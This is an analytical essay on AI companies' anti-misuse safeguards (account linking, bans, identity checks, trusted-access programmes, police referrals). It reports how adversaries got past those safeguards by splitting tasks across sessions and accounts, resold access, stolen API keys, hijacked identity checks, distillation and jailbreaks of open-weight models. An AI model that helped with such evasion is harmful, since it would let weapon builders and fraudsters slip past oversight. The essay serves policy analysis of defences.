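On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable systems, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers fell short of what the company thinks "more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause, also reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), had already pushed back some launches. Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model.

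A company that makes money from new models has little reason to exaggerate the faults in its filters, so the admission is fairly strong evidence that the faults are real. The classifiers have not necessarily become worse. A filter that lets through one dangerous answer in 1,000 may be acceptable when the answers are mediocre but not when they would help an expert build a weapon, so safeguards have to improve along with the models to keep the risk from rising.

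The pause will make little difference to casual users, who can do most of the harm within their reach with models already on sale. It matters more for determined adversaries, because they are best able to use whatever a stronger model adds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that one company's responsible practices can put pressure on others to adopt them. But so far the pause binds only Anthropic, so an adversary can get a more capable model from whichever competitor releases one first.

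## Account checks, bans and restricted access

A company often knows more about a customer than its model can read in one conversation. It may have the customer's name, payment card, approximate location and months of earlier messages. This information can help the company judge a request when the text doesn't show the customer's intent, as when a hospital engineer and an arms buyer ask for the same price quote.

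### Connecting messages and accounts

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and split the work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The company eventually found the group through an internal investigation and banned its accounts, but by then the group had test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and the group asked Claude why within hours.

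In the other case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents. Anthropic writes that each request seemed mundane. But the manager also used Claude to write a director's briefings, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An investigator reading the whole account could discover this purpose, which a filter could not have detected from a single request for a quote.

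A company can therefore detect a split task by connecting messages, provided the pieces reach it through accounts it can link. However long it watches an account, it can find a hidden purpose only if that purpose appears somewhere in its records, such as in another message or the name of an employer.

An attacker can quickly weaken the evidence by spreading requests over several accounts. In the earlier example of an attacker among 10,000 programmers, twenty suspicious requests from one account raised the chance of an attack to about 1 in 4. If the attacker instead sends two of those requests from each of ten accounts, the chance for each account falls to about 1 in 4,400.

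Companies therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic uses metadata (information about an account's activity other than the content of its messages) and tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. It linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team developing attack drones. Eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work and would have looked harmless if checked on their own.

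Software can suggest such links, but people usually have to decide what they mean. An Anthropic classifier blocked the chikungunya grant application, and human investigators then discovered the platform behind it. The sequence of an account's actions also matters. Guru and colleagues found that the 2025 espionage group used 30 attack techniques, fewer than several accounts rated low risk. The group stood out because its AI agent chained the techniques together and chose the next step itself. Anthropic is developing ways to detect such sequences.

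Investigators need records, but some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their messages. The virologists' platform used such a service, which hid what the platform's customers were asking. Anthropic now considers data retention necessary for offering advanced biology safely.

Even complete records cover only one company's customers. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that an operator may use different AI models at different stages of the work. A tip from another company can supply some of the missing information, as WhatsApp's did in the Cambodian scam case.

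| Safeguard | Recognition failures it can repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linking messages and accounts | Split tasks, and hidden purposes that appear elsewhere in the records | Work spread over accounts that the company can't connect |
| Human investigation | The same, and some dual-use requests | Slow enough that harm may come first |
| Identity, payment and location checks | Some dual-use requests and hidden purposes | False, stolen or borrowed identities |
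| Data retention | None alone, but investigators depend on it | Customers with exemptions |
| Sharing findings | Tasks split between companies | Companies that don't take part |
| Bans | None, because a ban follows recognition | New accounts |

### False locations, resold access and stolen keys

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Many people there use it anyway, by disguising their location or paying a reseller. Resellers open large numbers of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then pass their customers' requests through them. The reseller account behind the smallpox-related grant application served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

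Reselling undermines account monitoring because it mixes many people's projects in one account and may spread one person's project across several. Banning a resold account also cuts off everyone who was using it, including people who did nothing worse than evade a regional limit.

Some attackers use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that developers use to connect their software to a model and that the AI company uses to bill them. A thief with a key can use the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The activist who attacked European political parties worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. Extortionists used one victim's key for about three weeks while attacking other organisations. Checking the owner's identity would not have helped in either case, because the owner was a real customer. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers'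 systems, not its own.

The trades in resold access and stolen logins also supply each other. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers advertised cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their Claude logins, which it sold to other resellers.

Determined adversaries can prepare for a ban by keeping spare accounts. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and quickly moved to a second set when Anthropic banned the first. A ban is a bigger obstacle for someone with one account and one payment card, though the Tumbler Ridge attacker still opened a second account.

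Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to get. Anthropic can demand one when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must present a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. But one criminal group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services, then took over the verified sessions. A check confirms only who was present at the time, and someone else may use the account later.

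Anthropic has also searched by institution instead of waiting for an alarming request, as in the 30-day review that found about 35 research efforts at adversarial state institutions. The company says such users routinely evade its access controls, so its regional limits evidently don't keep them all out. Most of the 35 efforts were ordinary science, so an institution's name is a weak sign of harmful research. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 35 its other safeguards had already flagged, which would have given a rare indication of how much those safeguards miss.

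### What the number of bans measures

Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, 690,000 in the first half of 2025, and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful bans, repeats the last figure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

The number of accounts Anthropic banned could have risen eightfold without an equal rise in misuse. The total covers breaches of any of the company's rules, including its regional limits, and one operator with 5,000 fake accounts adds 5,000 to it. Claude may also have gained users, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting fake accounts.

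Nor does the total indicate how much misuse the company misses. Leaving mistakes aside,

bans for misuse = abusive accounts × share detected.

A company that bans 9,000 abusive accounts may have caught 90% of 10,000 or 10% of 90,000. To estimate the share it caught, it needs a second way of finding abusive accounts. If its usual system finds 600 and a separate search finds 100, including 60 of the same accounts, the usual system seems to catch about 60%, which implies roughly 1,000 abusive accounts in all. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. An account that is well hidden from one is probably well hidden from the other, so the true number would be higher.

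Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. A network may have a handful of accounts or hundreds, so this number can't be compared with Anthropic's.

Appeals give some idea of how many bans are mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of those appealed, compared with about 3.3% in the previous half-year. It may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. The 42,000 are only 0.4% of all bans, but most banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as those that were appealed, about 1.2 million bans would have been wrongful. The true number is probably lower than that, since the operator of a fake account has little reason to appeal, but higher than 42,000.

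No AI Lockout complains that an ordinary user's only recourse is "a form and silence", and calls for every appeal to receive a real review and a real reason. Anthropic points to its appeal process, in which its safeguards team reviews disputed bans. A detailed explanation of a ban would help an innocent customer, but it would also show a reseller which signals to avoid.

### Trusted access

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted users help that they withhold from the public, an arrangement known as trusted access. When a request is dual-use, the company checks the person or organisation making it instead of relying on the wording.

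Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI has two tiers for cybersecurity, under the name Daybreak. For biology, Anthropic has set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the American government. OpenAI has one biology programme for its general models, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and another for specialised models, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

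| Programme | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | Identity or business registration, type of work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Also evidence of professional security testing | Authorised penetration testing and writing attack code |
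| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the American government | The riskiest authorised testing |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Identity, trustworthiness, intended use | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Also the organisation's security capabilities | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models |
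| Anthropic life sciences | Life scientists, at first only in American organisations | Professional need, under a process developed with the government | Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research |
| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | Use of general models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations, and laboratories at American universities | The organisation, its research and its intended use | Specialised biology models in two tiers |

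Approval mainly changes what a model will agree to do. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) likewise says the company trained its specialised model primarily to be more permissive, not more capable. In OpenAI's illustration, the ordinary model refused to write a working attack on a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders wrote one to test a repair but wouldn't use it on a live system, which only the specialised model agreed to do.

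Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data for users in every access tier, along with any request that states a malicious intent. OpenAI requires its users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test. A model can't verify that permission, so OpenAI has to rely on its vetting, the contract and later monitoring.

Anthropic requires more evidence as the risk rises. A company's own testing team has to show that the company runs an established security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The team also needs professional certifications, published work or an earlier test report. Anthropic limits this tier to 75 users per organisation and the highest tier to 25.

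Vetted accounts are also attractive targets, and Anthropic reports that some groups have tried to reach restricted models through these programmes. Members of Anthropic's programme must replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the extortionists who used a stolen key for three weeks would have lost it within one week. Even members in the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys from 15 December 2026.

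In biology, OpenAI asks organisations to control the risk from their own staff, for instance by reviewing who has access, and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules could help against a rogue employee, but would do less about the scientists in Anthropic's five cases. Some of them apparently worked for credible institutions that supported their research, and a check that the research fits the institution's mission would have confirmed that support. The company must then decide which institutions and governments it trusts, and it cannot do that by testing scientific competence.

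The companies describe how they admit users in much more detail than they describe the programmes' results. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that early users of GPT-5.5-Cyber had confirmed serious flaws, and promised details later. Cisco and Intel praised the models, but they are partners in the programme and offered no comparison with their previous tools. Without figures for attacks prevented, or for members who misused their access, it is hard to say how much the programmes have achieved.

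The evidence for keeping the strongest models restricted is slightly better. Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and failed. But Anthropic released Fable only in June, near the end of the period the report covers, and the company can report only the misuse it noticed.

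### Privacy and unequal access

Safeguards that depend on knowing who customers are require companies to collect more information about them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that when Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users worried about what would happen to their documents. Anthropic says that a specialist company, Persona, holds the ID images, and that Anthropic doesn't copy them or use them to train models. Anthropic can still view the records when needed, such as during an appeal, and must hand over data when the law requires it.

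Stored conversations may be more sensitive than a passport photograph, since they can contain unpublished research or a company's security flaws. Anthropic therefore designed a system for business customers that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated safeguards still look for misuse, but by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This should work well if an employee misbehaves or a thief uses the company's key, but it is less reassuring if the customer itself is the one misusing the model. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in stages from autumn 2026, and in the meantime it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention.

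Vetting also favours large, established organisations, especially American ones. An independent security researcher can get only the lowest tier from either company. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work before Anthropic will consider it for Red Team Access. Anthropic's October 2026 *Cyber Verification Program* guidance says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether a government could force the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

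Governments can narrow access further. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred all users outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models. The administration later lifted the ban, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*, but the ban showed that a hospital in Germany or a power company in Kenya could lose a defensive tool overnight because of a decision in Washington.

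OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told biologists and chemists that Fable would keep blocking their professional questions for now. Both companies say they are widening access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced in September that eligible organisations worldwide could apply, though the separate route for academic laboratories still covers only American universities. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more foreign partners, and it aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days.

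### When to tell the police

A ban may not be enough when a user seems ready to hurt someone. In its letter to the Canadian government about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers had examined the attacker's account but that it had not met the company's threshold for referral to police.

OpenAI then promised to lower that threshold by reporting credible threats even when a user hadn't named a target or a time, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The company would also set up a direct contact for Canadian police, according to Shankar (2026) in *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*.

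Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referral figure. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so 200 referrals in three months is roughly one for every five million users, and the threshold for referral still seems high. But the number doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous, or how many dangerous people OpenAI decided not to report. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, says the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. That report would be most useful if it included what police found when they followed up on referrals.

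Anthropic also refers users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one about a user in San Francisco who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

If a company sets a low threshold for reporting users to the police, officers may arrive at the home of a novelist, or of someone who told a chatbot about a violent thought because the thought frightened them. If people expect this, some will stop confiding in chatbots, which then can't direct them to help. If the threshold is high, the company will sometimes fail to report a user it had been monitoring, and later learn from the news that the user committed murder.

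Reporting is easier when the evidence is clear. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploaded files against known abuse images. No such list exists for threats, so reviewers have to judge them from what a stranger has typed. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. A law could apply one public threshold to every company, though employees would still have to decide which threats met it.

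### Users who go elsewhere

A user blocked by one company can try another, as the virologists' platform did. Anthropic also says that employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer it accuses of copying Claude's abilities, gave up on Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

Those companies could still have noticed and banned them, but an open-weight model has no accounts to ban. People who download it can run it without showing identification or sending their messages to its developer. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude but was already running another model on an internal network, and had connected that model to software for choosing targets. Banning the researcher's Claude account didn't affect the other model.

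The safeguards inside open-weight models are also easier to defeat. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, testers took minutes to defeat the safeguards of one open-weight model and hours to defeat those of a well-defended commercial model. Some hosted models also have weak safeguards, as FAR.AI's cheap jailbreak of Grok 4.5 showed in 2026, but Grok's developer, xAI, can at least repair its filters and close accounts.

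At the end of 2026, open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones in capability. People pay resellers and steal keys to reach Claude when they could download another model for free, which suggests that the gap matters to them. Convenience must also explain part of this, because the scientist studying bird flu kept using two small or ageing Claude models from 2025 even though open-weight models had probably caught up with them by then.

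Weak account controls may also help close the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba's copying campaign involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and that Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models, some of which are open-weight. In Anthropic's research, a model trained on a stronger model's answers could gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when few of the answers concerned those subjects, but it didn't acquire the stronger model's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these developers and has an interest in stricter rules for them, but the process it describes is plausible.

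Whether a blocked user switches to another model probably depends on how hard the task is. Casual users can easily open another company's chatbot, but they are unlikely to install a model themselves, and some will give up. Fraudsters lose very little by switching, because a somewhat weaker model can still write convincing love letters in several languages. Britain's cybersecurity agency has seen attackers use cheap open-weight models for routine break-ins.

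Restrictions matter most to people who need abilities that only the newest models have, such as finding unknown software flaws or redesigning a virus. They would lose the most by switching to an open-weight model, so they have the strongest reason to keep evading the checks, and many have the money to do so. If the checks keep them out, they have to wait several months for an open-weight model with the same abilities, but a reseller who can supply the restricted model sooner removes almost all of that delay.
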